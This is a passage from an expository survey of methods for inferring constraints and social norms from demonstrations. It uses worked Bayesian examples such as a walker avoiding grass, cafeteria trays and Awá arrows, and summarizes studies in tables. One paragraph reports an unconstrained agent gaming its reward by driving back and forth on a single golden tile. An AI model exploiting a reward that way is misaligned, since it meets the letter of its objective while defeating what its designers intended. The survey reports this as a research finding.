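| Road forbidden | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.019 |
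| Both forbidden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Three walks on the path therefore favor a rule against the grass over no rule by about 27 to 1. The 0.24 plays the same role as the base rate *q* in the calculation about the shop's emails. Here the learner can calculate that rate if it correctly understands what people want.

In the last row, forbidding the road as well makes the three walks another 2.6 times as likely, even though the road is the longest way home and people would seldom take it anyway. The same problem arises with any set of demonstrations. Their rewards are fixed, so their probability can rise only if *Z*(*C*) shrinks, and every ban on something undemonstrated shrinks it. Without some limit, the method forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do.

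A prior could make the learner more cautious about inferring prohibitions. If the learner initially assigns a 10% chance to a rule against the grass and, independently, a 10% chance to a rule against the road, the three walks raise these to about 77% and 20%. Scobee and Sastry treat all sets of constraints as equally likely at the start, so they need another way to limit what the learner infers.

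### Adding one constraint at a time

As a check, the algorithm builds up the set of constraints slowly and stops early. A candidate constraint can forbid a state (being on a particular square), an action (moving diagonally) or a feature that many squares share (being grass). The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Predict how someone with the known goal would behave under the constraints found so far. At the start there are none.
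2. Set aside every candidate that would forbid something in a demonstration.
3. Of the remaining candidates, choose the one that would rule out the largest share of the predicted routes.
4. Measure how much this constraint brings the predictions closer to the demonstrations. If the improvement is above a threshold, add the constraint and return to step 1. If not, stop.

Choosing greedily like this is not always optimal, but the chosen set always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

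The measure in step 4 is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the predicted routes occur exactly as often as the demonstrated ones and grows as they differ. When every demonstrated walk stays on the path, the divergence is 1.41 with no rule, 0.31 once the grass is forbidden, and 0 once the road is forbidden too. The rule against the grass improves the match by 1.09 and the rule against the road by 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the procedure would accept only the rule against the grass. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use in their main results, it would accept both.

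They chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, whereas the probability of a whole set shrinks with each demonstration added. This is a drawback for a learner with few examples, because the measure does not reflect how much evidence there is. One walk on the path favors the rule against walking on the grass by only 3 to 1, but the KL improvement is 1.09 whether the learner has seen one walk or a hundred.

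More walks also help by giving people the chance to use the other permitted routes. Suppose the grass is forbidden and the road is not. After one walk, an algorithm with a threshold of 0.1 always learns a false rule, because it forbids whichever permitted route the walker didn't take. It learns a false rule 41% of the time after three walks, and about 4% of the time after ten.

Scobee and Sastry found the same pattern on a 9-by-9 grid with simulated demonstrators. A larger share of the inferred constraints was false when there were fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden squares, but it missed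 a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so the demonstrators would rarely have made that move anyway, and demonstrations can't reveal a ban on a move that nobody would make if it were allowed.

No threshold cleanly separates true constraints from false ones. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extended the method to worlds where actions have uncertain results and tested it on 100 simulated demonstrations. The gains fell off after the fourth constraint, but the fifth was still correct. The sixth was a mistake, on the edge of the area the demonstrators had covered.

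### Sixteen people and an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked across a room to a fixed goal with an obstacle in the way, and the researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares. The algorithm had no information about the obstacle but inferred that something was in the middle of the room. It did not mark every square of the obstacle, but the squares it marked made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three free squares. A lower threshold might have filled in the rest of the obstacle, but at the risk of more false constraints.

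To estimate what the volunteers wanted, the researchers first used IRL on recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, and took the resulting reward function as the known goal. Its predictions already included any habit of veering to one side, so the algorithm was less likely to mistake that habit for a constraint. An obstacle is easy to remove for comparison, but a learner can seldom observe how people would walk if there were no rules about grass.

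### From grids to robots

Checking every square is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) replaces the list of candidates with a neural network that estimates whether each combination of state and action is permitted. Training alternates between teaching an agent to collect as much reward as it can within the current constraints and adjusting the network to separate the agent's behavior from the expert's. An extra term in the training objective favors constraints that permit more, to discourage unnecessary bans.

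In one test, the agent earned points for driving onto golden tiles on a track. Without constraints, it collected more points than the expert by driving back and forth on a single tile. With constraints learned from the expert, it drove around the track as the designers had intended.

The more revealing test moved the constraints to other agents. A simulated four-legged robot called Ant learned from demonstrations to stay out of a region behind it. Anwar and colleagues then gave the learned constraint to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple robot with a different task. They did the same with the constraints from two other methods, one of which had done just as well as theirs on the original robot. The constraints from those two methods would have looked perfect on a count of violations alone, since none of the new agents using them entered the forbidden region. But these agents earned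 even less reward than an agent that knew of no constraints, apparently because the two methods had forbidden far too much.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. The researchers imposed their own constraints and trained artificial experts to obey them, because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the learner broke the imposed constraint.

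| Task | Classifier | Penalty added to reward | Maximum entropy | Range of possible constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 47 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 58 | 100 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 84 | 42 | 88 | 59 |
| Highway, speed limit | 33 | 14 | 31 | 24 |
| Highway, distance to other cars | 33 | 19 | 41 | 31 |

No method was best throughout. The method that adds a penalty to the reward broke the rules least often on the two highway tasks, but it drove badly, scoring about −19 and −17 while the others scored between −1 and 5. The method in the last column, proposed by Liu and colleagues, keeps a range of possible constraints instead of choosing one. It generally balanced safety and reward better, though it still broke the rule in more than half of the swimmer's runs. Each task had a single constraint, a known reward and experts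 trained on the constraint itself.

### When nobody knows what the demonstrators want

All the methods so far depend on knowing the reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, human drivers follow the same rules of the road but have different destinations and driving styles, which the learner is not told.

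Lindner and colleagues prove that ordinary IRL can fail to capture rules as penalties. Suppose a rule lets people cross the lawn on at most half of all days. A law-abiding walker does best by crossing on exactly half of them, perhaps by tossing a coin. A reward function makes the coin toss optimal only if crossing and going around are equally good. But then crossing every day is optimal too, so a learner may break the rule even if its reward function fits the walker's behavior perfectly.

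They also show that a single penalty may not work for everyone. Suppose crossing saves one walker one point and another walker five. To make the coin toss optimal, the penalty would have to be exactly one point for the first walker and exactly five for the second, so no shared penalty can represent the rule, even though it is the same for both.

Their own method, CoCoRL, relies on the fact that mixtures of safe behavior are safe under limits of this kind. If one law-abiding person crosses on 20% of days and another on 50%, any rate in between must be allowed. With several features, such as speed and distance to other cars, the safe set contains every weighted average of what the demonstrators did. CoCoRL treats everything outside these averages as forbidden. Lindner and colleagues prove that without further assumptions no larger set is guaranteed to be safe.

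So CoCoRL deliberately does what Scobee and Sastry tried to prevent. After three walks on the path, it would forbid both the grass and the road. This makes sense when breaking a real rule is much worse than obeying a false one, but the learner needs many varied demonstrations before it can do much. In a simulated driving task at an intersection, CoCoRL stayed safe throughout but needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. With fewer, the safe set was sometimes so small that the program could not find a way to drive within it, and the car stood still. The IRL methods drove reasonably well and mostly avoided crashes, which would also have reduced their reward, but they ignored speed limits and followed other cars too closely.

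Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, object that a learner restricted to replaying what experts did can't generalize and may do very badly on a new task. This is slightly overstated. CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right and could then drive straight on, but only because a mixture of the demonstrated behavior happened to cover the new task.

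Kim and colleagues also assume the rewards are known, but they use demonstrations of several tasks. A kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making toast or clearing the table. If it sees only demonstrations of making toast, it may treat everything else as forbidden. A demonstration of clearing the table shows that many of those things are allowed. Similarly, if the walker takes the road on one errand, the learner can drop its false rule against the road.

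### What safe demonstrations cannot settle

Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which they describe as strong, for recovering the constraint exactly from experts across different tasks. There must be as many distinct experts as there are combinations of state and action, and each expert must give up some reward because of the constraint. On a 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves, that is up to 648 experts. Kim and colleagues conclude that exact recovery is the wrong aim on realistic problems and that researchers should ask for an agent that is at least as safe as the expert.

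Even unlimited safe demonstrations can't distinguish a rule against failure from a rule against every state that makes failure unavoidable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, imagine a driver steering through a forest. The true constraint is not to hit a tree. But a good driver also never gets into a position from which a crash is unavoidable, such as heading for a trunk at high speed from two meters away. Forbidding the tree and forbidding this larger zone therefore lead to exactly the same driving. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, constraint learning recovers the larger zone.

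This does no harm for the original car, and the wider ban may even make learning easier. But the size of the zone depends on the car's brakes and steering. If the learner passes the constraint to a more agile car, that car will avoid places where it would be safe. A heavier car may enter places where it cannot stop in time. The learner has recorded two requirements as one prohibition. Every car must avoid the tree, but staying out of the zone around it is only a means to that end.

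A related mistake comes from the equipment used for teaching. People who operate a robot through an awkward interface tend to move it slowly and in separate segments. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) points out that IRL infers reward functions that reflect the limits of the interface. The robot could take a direct diagonal route, but it learns to avoid one because the controls made diagonal movement difficult for the person.

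One way to infer fewer prohibitions is to count only better routes as evidence, as Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) do in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. If the demonstrator could have taken a better route and didn't, something along it must be off limits. The grass is a better way home than the path, so it may be forbidden. The road is worse, so the walker's failure to use it needs no explanation, and the method doesn't infer a false rule against it. This reasoning depends on a careful demonstrator, because missing a shortcut through carelessness looks the same as avoiding it to obey a rule. It also shows only that something on the better route is forbidden, not which part.

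*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) develops this idea for robots whose movements are too complicated to write as equations. The method first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. It then generates routes close to the demonstrated ones that would have earned more reward, and trains a network to treat them as violations. It also looks for places where the expert seems to be at the limit of what is allowed, so that a small change would have increased the reward if no constraint had prevented it. In simulations, the method produced safer behavior than earlier methods that learn from stored data, without needing recordings of anyone breaking the rules.

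### Few demonstrations

When there are few demonstrations, some researchers let the learner be cautious and try to show how cautious it is. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user set a confidence level, such as 90%. The method then looks for a constraint that, with that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

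In a simplified version, the learner estimates what share of people would accept a certain maneuver, starting with no idea. After seeing an expert perform one comparable maneuver, it can be 90% sure that the share is above 0.32. This lower limit rises to 0.56 after three examples and 0.90 after 20. A learner that acts on the limit is therefore very restricted at first and becomes less so as it sees more examples. If the restrictions keep the agent from doing its job well enough, the method reports that it needs more demonstrations. This is more useful than a confident false rule, at least when someone is available to provide more demonstrations.

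How quickly more examples help depends on the task. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a robot learns a partner's limitations by observing earlier cooperation. With two mobile robot arms, the error in the inferred constraints fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight, where 0 means every constraint is right. Watching how the other member of the pair adjusted to the limited partner also helped, roughly halving the error in another setting with two fixed arms. However, these constraints are physical limits, and people may adjust less visibly to a companion who is following a rule.

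The learner can also help choose the demonstrations, a choice that *Showing versus doing* left to the teacher. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) steers collection toward demonstrations that would reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. After three walks on the path, such a learner might ask to see someone go to a house on the far side of the road.

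### A dislike that looks like a rule

The 27 to 1 evidence for a rule against the grass depends on the assumed rewards. Suppose the walker hates wet shoes, so crossing the grass has a reward of −4. Without a rule, the walker then takes the path about 67% of the time, and the probability of three walks on the path is 0.29. With a rule, it is 0.39, as before. For a learner who knows about the shoes, the evidence for a rule is therefore only about 1.3 to 1.

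Even a one-in-five chance, in the learner's estimate, that the walker hates wet grass lowers the odds to about 5.5 to 1. Watching the same walker for longer doesn't help much, because a lasting dislike would produce the same walks day after day. A learner that ignores this possibility will become more and more certain of a rule that doesn't exist.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to learn preferences and constraints together. In their simulation, some demonstrators prefer grass, others prefer rocks, and nobody can enter water. The learner gets 20 unlabeled routes, ten from each type. It sorts them into groups, estimates each group's preferences, and adds a constraint only if doing so makes the full set of routes more likely. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary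 squares that nobody had visited, and it made more such mistakes when it had only one demonstration. Shah and colleagues note that if the threshold for adding a constraint is too low, the algorithm will mark squares as forbidden when the demonstrators merely disliked them.

Their method had an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. Separating the two types contributed little to this improvement. In a further test, a version that assumed everyone had the same tastes had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.023 for the full version, and results varied between runs by more than that difference. The advantage over the older methods may come mostly from estimating preferences instead of taking them as given.

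### One walk across the grass

A false assumption about the goal leads the learner to infer rules that don't exist. A single careless demonstrator can cause the opposite error, where the learner misses a real rule. In Scobee and Sastry's model, if one person in a thousand cuts across the lawn, the learner misses the rule against walking on the grass, even if the other 999 keep off it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and suggest relaxing this requirement in later work.

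Allowing for a little rule-breaking makes a large difference. Suppose people subject to the rule still cross the grass 5% of the time. Nine walks on the path and one across the grass then favor the rule by about 900 to 1. Three walks on the path and one across the grass favor it by less than 2 to 1, which seems about right for such mixed evidence.

Neural networks make some allowance of this kind automatically, since they usually give each action a degree of permission between 0 and 1 rather than ruling it out completely. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding violations until 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained one. All four methods broke more rules as the share rose. The maximum-entropy method held up best, but it also did much worse at 80%.

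Another remedy is to tell the learner which demonstrations are better. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024), people sort demonstrations into ranked groups, so that a serious violation can count for more than a slight one. If someone ranks a walk across the lawn below the other demonstrations, that walk is evidence for the rule, whereas in the original method it would have eliminated the rule.

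## A cafeteria tray and rules with no visible use

A learner that watches only one person avoid the grass can't tell whether a rule forbids crossing it or the person dislikes wet shoes, however many walks it sees. Watching other people helps because the rule would apply to all of them, but few will share the dislike.

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people infer norms by assuming that each person has their own desires but that any norm applies to everyone present. They imagine a visitor in a foreign cafeteria that has no signs about trays. One diner walks across the room to return a tray, and could be following a custom or a personal preference. A second leaves without returning theirs. A third goes up to the second and complains loudly. Because the visitor assumes that any norm applies to all the diners, evidence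 about it adds up from one diner to the next.

Suppose the visitor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the cafeteria has a norm of returning trays. If there is no norm, three in ten people are tidy and always return their trays, and the rest never do. If there is one, nine in ten always do. Seeing one diner return a tray then triples the odds of a norm and raises its probability to 43%. Watching the same diner on later visits adds no evidence, but if five different diners each return a tray, the odds rise by a factor of 243 and the probability reaches 98%.

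In Tan and Ong's story, the probability that there is a norm rises to 43% after the first diner and drops to 10% when the second leaves a tray behind. Suppose three bystanders in ten would complain if there were a norm, and one in a hundred if there weren't. The third diner's complaint then multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability to 76%. If the third diner had kept quiet, the probability would have fallen only to 7%, because most people keep quiet either way.

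A complaint doesn't prove that a norm exists, since the third diner may just want a clean table. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a critique of the idea that people have a special psychology for norms, suggests an even simpler explanation for much of what looks like enforcement: unfamiliar behavior makes people feel bad, and they become less friendly. If one bystander in ten would complain about anything unfamiliar, the complaint raises the probability of a norm only to 24%. The same doubt applies to the children who protested when a puppet skipped a useless step, although most of them used the language of obligation.

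### Whether norms change what people want

Tan and Ong compared three models of how ordinary people think norms work. Each model includes a possible norm, an actor who may follow it, a judge who may enforce it, and what the actor and judge each want.

In the fully connected model, a norm affects what people want and also directly affects what they do. Some diners come to like returning trays, and others do it only to avoid trouble. In the joint-effect model, the norm affects what people do but not what they want, which resembles Kant's contrast between duty and desire. In the desire-mediation model, the norm can affect behavior only by changing what people want, which follows Hume's view that only desires move people to act.

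Tan and Ong recruited 200 Americans online and gave them two stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table while Casey watches. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches. Some participants estimated how likely the norm and the desires were to begin with, and how people would act with or without them. Tan and Ong used these answers to set the numbers in the models. About 50 other participants per story rated how likely the norm and the desires were after learning what the characters did, and Tan and Ong compared these ratings with the models' predictions. The table gives the correlations, including those for two simplified models.

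| Model | Returning trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The fully connected model did best for littering, but for trays it came behind both of its rivals and tied with the model that used desires alone. Tan and Ong suggest this is because a ban on littering often conflicts with what people want. When Avery drops the paper, the desire-mediation model attributes this mainly to Avery's desires, so its estimate of the probability that the norm exists stays too high. The fully connected model also treats the littering as direct evidence that there is no norm, as participants did.

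Tan and Ong favor the fully connected model, but its average correlation over the two stories is only slightly higher than the joint-effect model's (0.939 against 0.931). The better evidence for it is that participants also thought a norm makes people more likely to want to comply, and that a norm affects behavior even when two people want the same thing.

The experiment tested only part of the theory. Each story had one actor and one judge, so the experiment couldn't show how people combine evidence from a roomful of diners. The norms were also familiar, and many participants were sure of them before anyone in the story acted. This made a drop in belief after a violation easier to detect than a rise after compliance.

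### Learning from others who seem to know

Tan later used the same idea to build artificial agents. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) placed them in a simulated world where they eat apples for reward. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirty, so someone has to clean it. The agents have their own territories, and some have the role of cleaner or farmer.

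A learner updates its belief in each possible norm by Bayes' rule. The likelihood is the probability of the others' actions if the norm holds, computed with the same softmax rule as in the coloured-tile game. An agent that walks past an easy apple on someone else's land gives up reward, which is evidence of a norm against taking such apples.

To keep the calculation manageable, the learner considers each norm as if it were the only one. It also assumes that all other agents already know the norms and are trying to follow them, so it doesn't have to work out what each of them believes.

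In the first experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms. The learner started by giving each of 68 candidate norms a 5% probability of being real, and it obeyed any that reached 95%. It picked up most of the real norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier agents that learned by trial and error needed millions. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. A quarter of the way through, that share had been 47%, so further watching added false norms faster than true ones. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% of what the learner accepted was real.

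Some of these errors were harmless. An agent that must clean the river when it is over 30% dirty must also clean it when it is over 40% dirty, and a learner that considers each norm separately will accept both. Other errors came from coincidence. The cleaners did their job so regularly that the river rarely got very dirty, and learners concluded that agents must not move when it was more than 55% dirty.

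The learner also tended to miss a real rule, that farmers must pay their cleaners in apples. Its average belief in this rule was only 0.4 after 300 steps. Farmers had to chase moving cleaners to pay them and often failed, and the learner treated these failures as evidence that the rule did not exist.

### How a shared mistake can last

Assuming that the others know the norms works well when they do. Suppose instead that three newcomers eat together in a cafeteria that has no tray norm, each with the same 20% suspicion as before that it has one. The first returns her tray because she likes tidy tables. The second sees this, raises his belief to 43% and returns his own to be safe. The third has now seen two people do it and is 69% sure. When the third returns a tray too, the first has seen two others do it and is also 69% sure, although the only real evidence any of them had was her own tidiness.

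Oldenburg and Tan observed something similar when they put three learners together with no experienced agents. Each learner tried out possible norms, more often choosing those it believed in more strongly, and watched what the others did. The group came to agree on a set of norms without punishing one another. Many of these norms were useless, such as not moving while facing east, which the group apparently adopted in six of the 13 runs. The researchers had given each agent an internal penalty for breaking any norm it believed in, which helps useless norms persist.

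Such a belief may start as a mistake and become true. If the three newcomers begin to scold people who leave their trays, the cafeteria then has a tray norm. Oldenburg and Tan's agents never scolded anyone, so they had only a shared belief.

Language models can also arrive at shared conventions by accident. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes experiments in which groups of models settled on conventions just by talking to one another. The groups developed strong collective biases even though each model seemed unbiased on its own, and a small group of committed models could overturn an established convention. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) cautions that different social processes can produce similar behavior in such groups, so agreement alone does not show that the models are following a norm.

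Real norms can also disappear. In another of Oldenburg and Tan's experiments, novices replaced older agents as they died. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties such as cleaning the river faded even when they lived for 600. A young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Agents also reconsidered every ten steps which norms to follow, so they often abandoned a duty halfway, which left the next generation with less to observe.

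### Arrows that nobody shoots

Men among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, ask what an AI system would learn if it watched these men to learn how to make arrows. With inverse reinforcement learning, it might work out which steps make an arrow fly well and leave out the rest.

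One Awá man makes arrows 2.3 meters long, far longer than anyone else's, and decorates them with bright feathers. The other Awá mock him and, according to the ethnographers who studied the group, see his arrows as a sign that he is losing his Awá identity.

The mockery is the best evidence of a rule, but even without it, the fact that a step does nothing would be poor evidence that it is optional. People need a reason to do tedious things, and if the result isn't the reason, a rule might be. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 1% chance that a rule requires some step, then sees three men perform it. If the step obviously improves the arrow, perhaps 95% of men would do it without a rule, so the probability of a rule stays at about 1%. If the step is tedious and pointless, and only 5% would do it without a rule, the probability rises to about 99%.

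Another possible reason is habit. If all three men learned the step from the same uncle, they provide little more evidence than one man would, and the probability of a rule is only about 17%.

A step may also have a use that nobody can see. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes Latin American groups that add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. The cooks generally can't explain this except as tradition. But the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can cause dementia and death. A learner that left out the ash would cook maize that looked fine and might not notice the harm for a long time.

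### What useless rules might do for a group

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to others. They stress that such rules are often very meaningful to the people who follow them, and they use a model to explore how these rules could still help a group.

In the model, 100 members meet in random pairs. At each meeting, one member is the potential victim of a violation and the other is a bystander. A third party breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher, someone who always punishes violations. If the rule is important, the potential victim gains a point when the bystander is a punisher and loses one otherwise. If the rule is silly, the potential victim neither gains nor loses points. Punishers give up a small amount of their score at every meeting to signal that they will punish. Everyone knows the rules but not how many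 members are punishers, and anyone can leave the group permanently.

Apart from the signaling cost, a member gains from staying only if more than half the members are punishers. Silly rules help members find out whether this is true, because members can watch bystanders without risking a point. Silly rules add meetings without replacing important ones, so if 90% of meetings concern silly rules, members see about ten bystanders for each important meeting.

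This matters most when members are unsure of one another. A member who expects 60% of the group to be punishers, based on only about two observations, will lower that estimate to 40% after meeting one non-punisher. A member with 50 observations will lower it only to 59%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups under each set of conditions. When 60% of members were punishers but everyone had become less confident, about three quarters of the groups with 90% silly rules survived to the 250th time step, provided that signaling placed little burden on members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilizing. When only 40% were punishers, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

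The argument holds only if people who enforce silly rules also enforce important ones. If neighbors who complain about clothes would ignore a theft, watching them complain gives members false confidence.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

Köster and colleagues found another possible benefit by training artificial agents to gather berries. Each berry was worth four points, but one of the 24 colors was poisonous. If an agent ate a poisonous berry, then 100 steps later its berries began to earn only one point each. By then it had eaten so many others that it could hardly tell which one had caused the drop.

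Agents could also zap each other, which took 20 points from the attacker and 35 from the target. In some groups, the researchers made the poisonous berry taboo. The others saw an agent change color when it ate the berry, and anyone who then zapped that agent gained a net 15 points. In other groups, the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo, with the same consequences.

Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when it was taboo, and they avoided it even better when a second berry was also taboo. Late in training, groups with two kinds of taboo berry ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one.

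Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the version of the study they published in 2022. Chasing and zapping an offender takes the same skill whichever taboo the offender broke, so the extra taboo lets agents learn it sooner. Other agents then learn faster what to avoid. When the researchers tested agents one at a time in an empty room, those trained with the extra taboo were quicker to zap an offender and more reluctant to eat the poison.

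The extra taboo significantly raised the group's total points in only three of the ten stages of training, all in the middle, and only two of those remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Because the researchers chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, the experiment can't show how such rules arise.

### What useless rules cost

Silly rules also have drawbacks. Each justified zap reduced the group's total by 20 points, whether or not the berry was poisonous. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, groups with more silly rules were more likely to shrink and collapse when members already had a good idea of how many punishers there were. Members learned little from the extra meetings, and punishers lost something in every one.

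A useless rule may also be an accident of history, like the ban on moving while facing east. Köster and colleagues discuss the idea that people pass on useless rules along with useful ones because they can't tell them apart. Others have suggested that such rules are easy ways to signal group membership. Neither explanation requires the rule to make the group better at enforcing other rules.

Some rules are also falling out of use. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot trained on examples of good behavior, such as children's stories, may keep following parenting norms that people have dropped.

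These are good reasons to question a rule, but they do not show that it is no longer in force. A newcomer who thinks the tray rule is pointless will still get scolded for breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a more useful role for the distinction between silly and important rules. An agent that can't follow every rule should give up the silly ones first. It should also expect silly rules to vary more from place to place, since a group can change its dress code for any reason or none, while most groups have some reason to limit speeding.

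### Language models as newcomers

Language models can predict everyday norms more accurately than individual people can, according to *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025). They do much worse when they have to work out an unfamiliar group's arbitrary rules on the spot. In Li and colleagues' simulated communities, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its goal without breaking a rule in 24.0% of episodes, less than half as often as Claude Opus 5, and smaller open models hardly ever did. The weaker models also got in other characters' way, which lengthened those characters' routes and lowered the community's welfare.

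A newcomer often can't tell from a sanction which rule someone broke, as Wynn and colleagues point out. Suppose a visitor sees a diner scolded in a language the visitor doesn't speak, after the diner has left a tray, kept a hat on and sat at the staff table. If the three actions were equally likely to be offenses beforehand, each now has a one-in-three chance of being the reason. If another diner then eats in a hat and nobody objects, the hat becomes a less likely explanation, but the visitor learns this only by noticing the lack of objection.

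Wynn and colleagues also argue that many earlier tests treat norms as fixed facts about a culture. Groups can change their norms quickly, sometimes within a single interaction, so a model that has memorized last year's customs may still need to watch how people react.

### How far a rule reaches

A learner may know that someone broke a rule and still not know what else the rule covers. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues studied this problem in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). They gave people examples of violations in which someone's action caused a certain outcome. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the study, reports that people applied the rule to other actions that caused such outcomes, but not to failures to prevent them. People extended the rule to those failures only if the examples included some.

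Nichols and colleagues explain this with the *size principle*, the preference for narrower hypotheses that also favors powers of two over even numbers. A rule against causing an outcome covers fewer cases than a rule against either causing or allowing it, so examples that all involve causing the outcome favor the narrower rule.

One example provides little evidence this way, though. If the wider rule covers twice as many cases, a single violation only doubles the odds of the narrower one. Yet Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that a single violation was enough for people in the earlier study to infer the narrower rule. They propose that people already expect rules to be about actions because most rules they have learned are. In one of their experiments, people who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely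 to think a new rule also prohibited allowing one.

People also have to infer whom a rule applies to. In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) showed 480 adults an imaginary island where, in most versions, two groups called Hibbles and Glerks lived together. About 35% of each group wore ribbons. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and were told that each was breaking a rule. They had to decide whether ribbons were against the rules for everyone or only for that group.

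If the group makes up a fraction *s* of the island, each example is 1/*s* times as likely under the narrower rule, so four examples favor that rule by a factor of (1/*s*)^4. The table compares the participants with a learner that starts at even odds.

| Group's share of the island | Learner's belief that the rule covers only that group | Participants who inferred this |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.8% | 71% |
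| 50% | 94% | 61% |
| 80% | 71% | 52% |

People shifted in the direction the size principle predicts, but by much less. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start out expecting rules to apply to everyone. But no single strength of expectation fits all three rows. If the share of participants choosing an answer reflects how strongly a typical person believed it, the starting odds in favor of a rule for everyone would have to be about 250 to 1 in the first row and only about 2 to 1 in the last. Perhaps participants did not treat the four examples as independent, since one experimenter had picked them all.

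The size principle can also make a learner too narrow. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, points out that many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A theory of moral learning has to explain how people learn the rules against these too. May also notes that what parents and society call a violation isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics.

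The blog post recommends asking what a rule is for. A learner who understands that the tray rule keeps tables clear for the next diner can work out that it also covers cups. Asking this can also expose a bad rule, such as one that lets only men vote, since it is hard to think of a purpose for voting rights that applies to men but not to women.

People can't always answer it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes implicit norms, which people have no standard way of putting into words. They usually agree about whether a particular act breaks one, though, so they could still tell a learner whether leaving a cup would be wrong.

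Even when a rule has no practical purpose, people may have reasons for it that help a learner predict what it covers. The Awá associate bright feathers with the world of spirits and ancestors, and women make them into the headbands and bracelets that men wear in rituals. A learner who knew this could reasonably guess that bright feathers would be out of place on other hunting gear too.

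## Robots that learn the wrong cue from a demonstration

Many robots learn from demonstrations without any information about the demonstrator's reasons. In *behavior cloning*, engineers record what an expert saw and did at each moment, then train a neural network to predict the action from the observation. The robot then feeds its own camera images to the network and carries out the predicted action. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) contrasts methods that reproduce how an expert acts with inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to infer why the expert acts that way.

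Training rewards the network for accurate predictions, regardless of which features it uses to make them. If an incidental feature of the demonstration predicts the expert's next action better than the real reason for that action does, the network will tend to rely on the incidental feature.

### A car that waits for its own brake light

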